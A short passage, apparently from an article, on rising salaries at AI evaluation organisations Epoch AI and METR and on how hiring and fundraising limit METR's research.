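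Pay has risen with demand for these skills. Epoch AI offered at most $80,000 for its first senior roles in 2022 and up to $250,000 for senior researchers in 2026. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of leading AI companies. Barnes has said that hiring is the main constraint on METR's research, and that fundraising also limits hiring because the companies METR evaluates keep raising pay for the same people.
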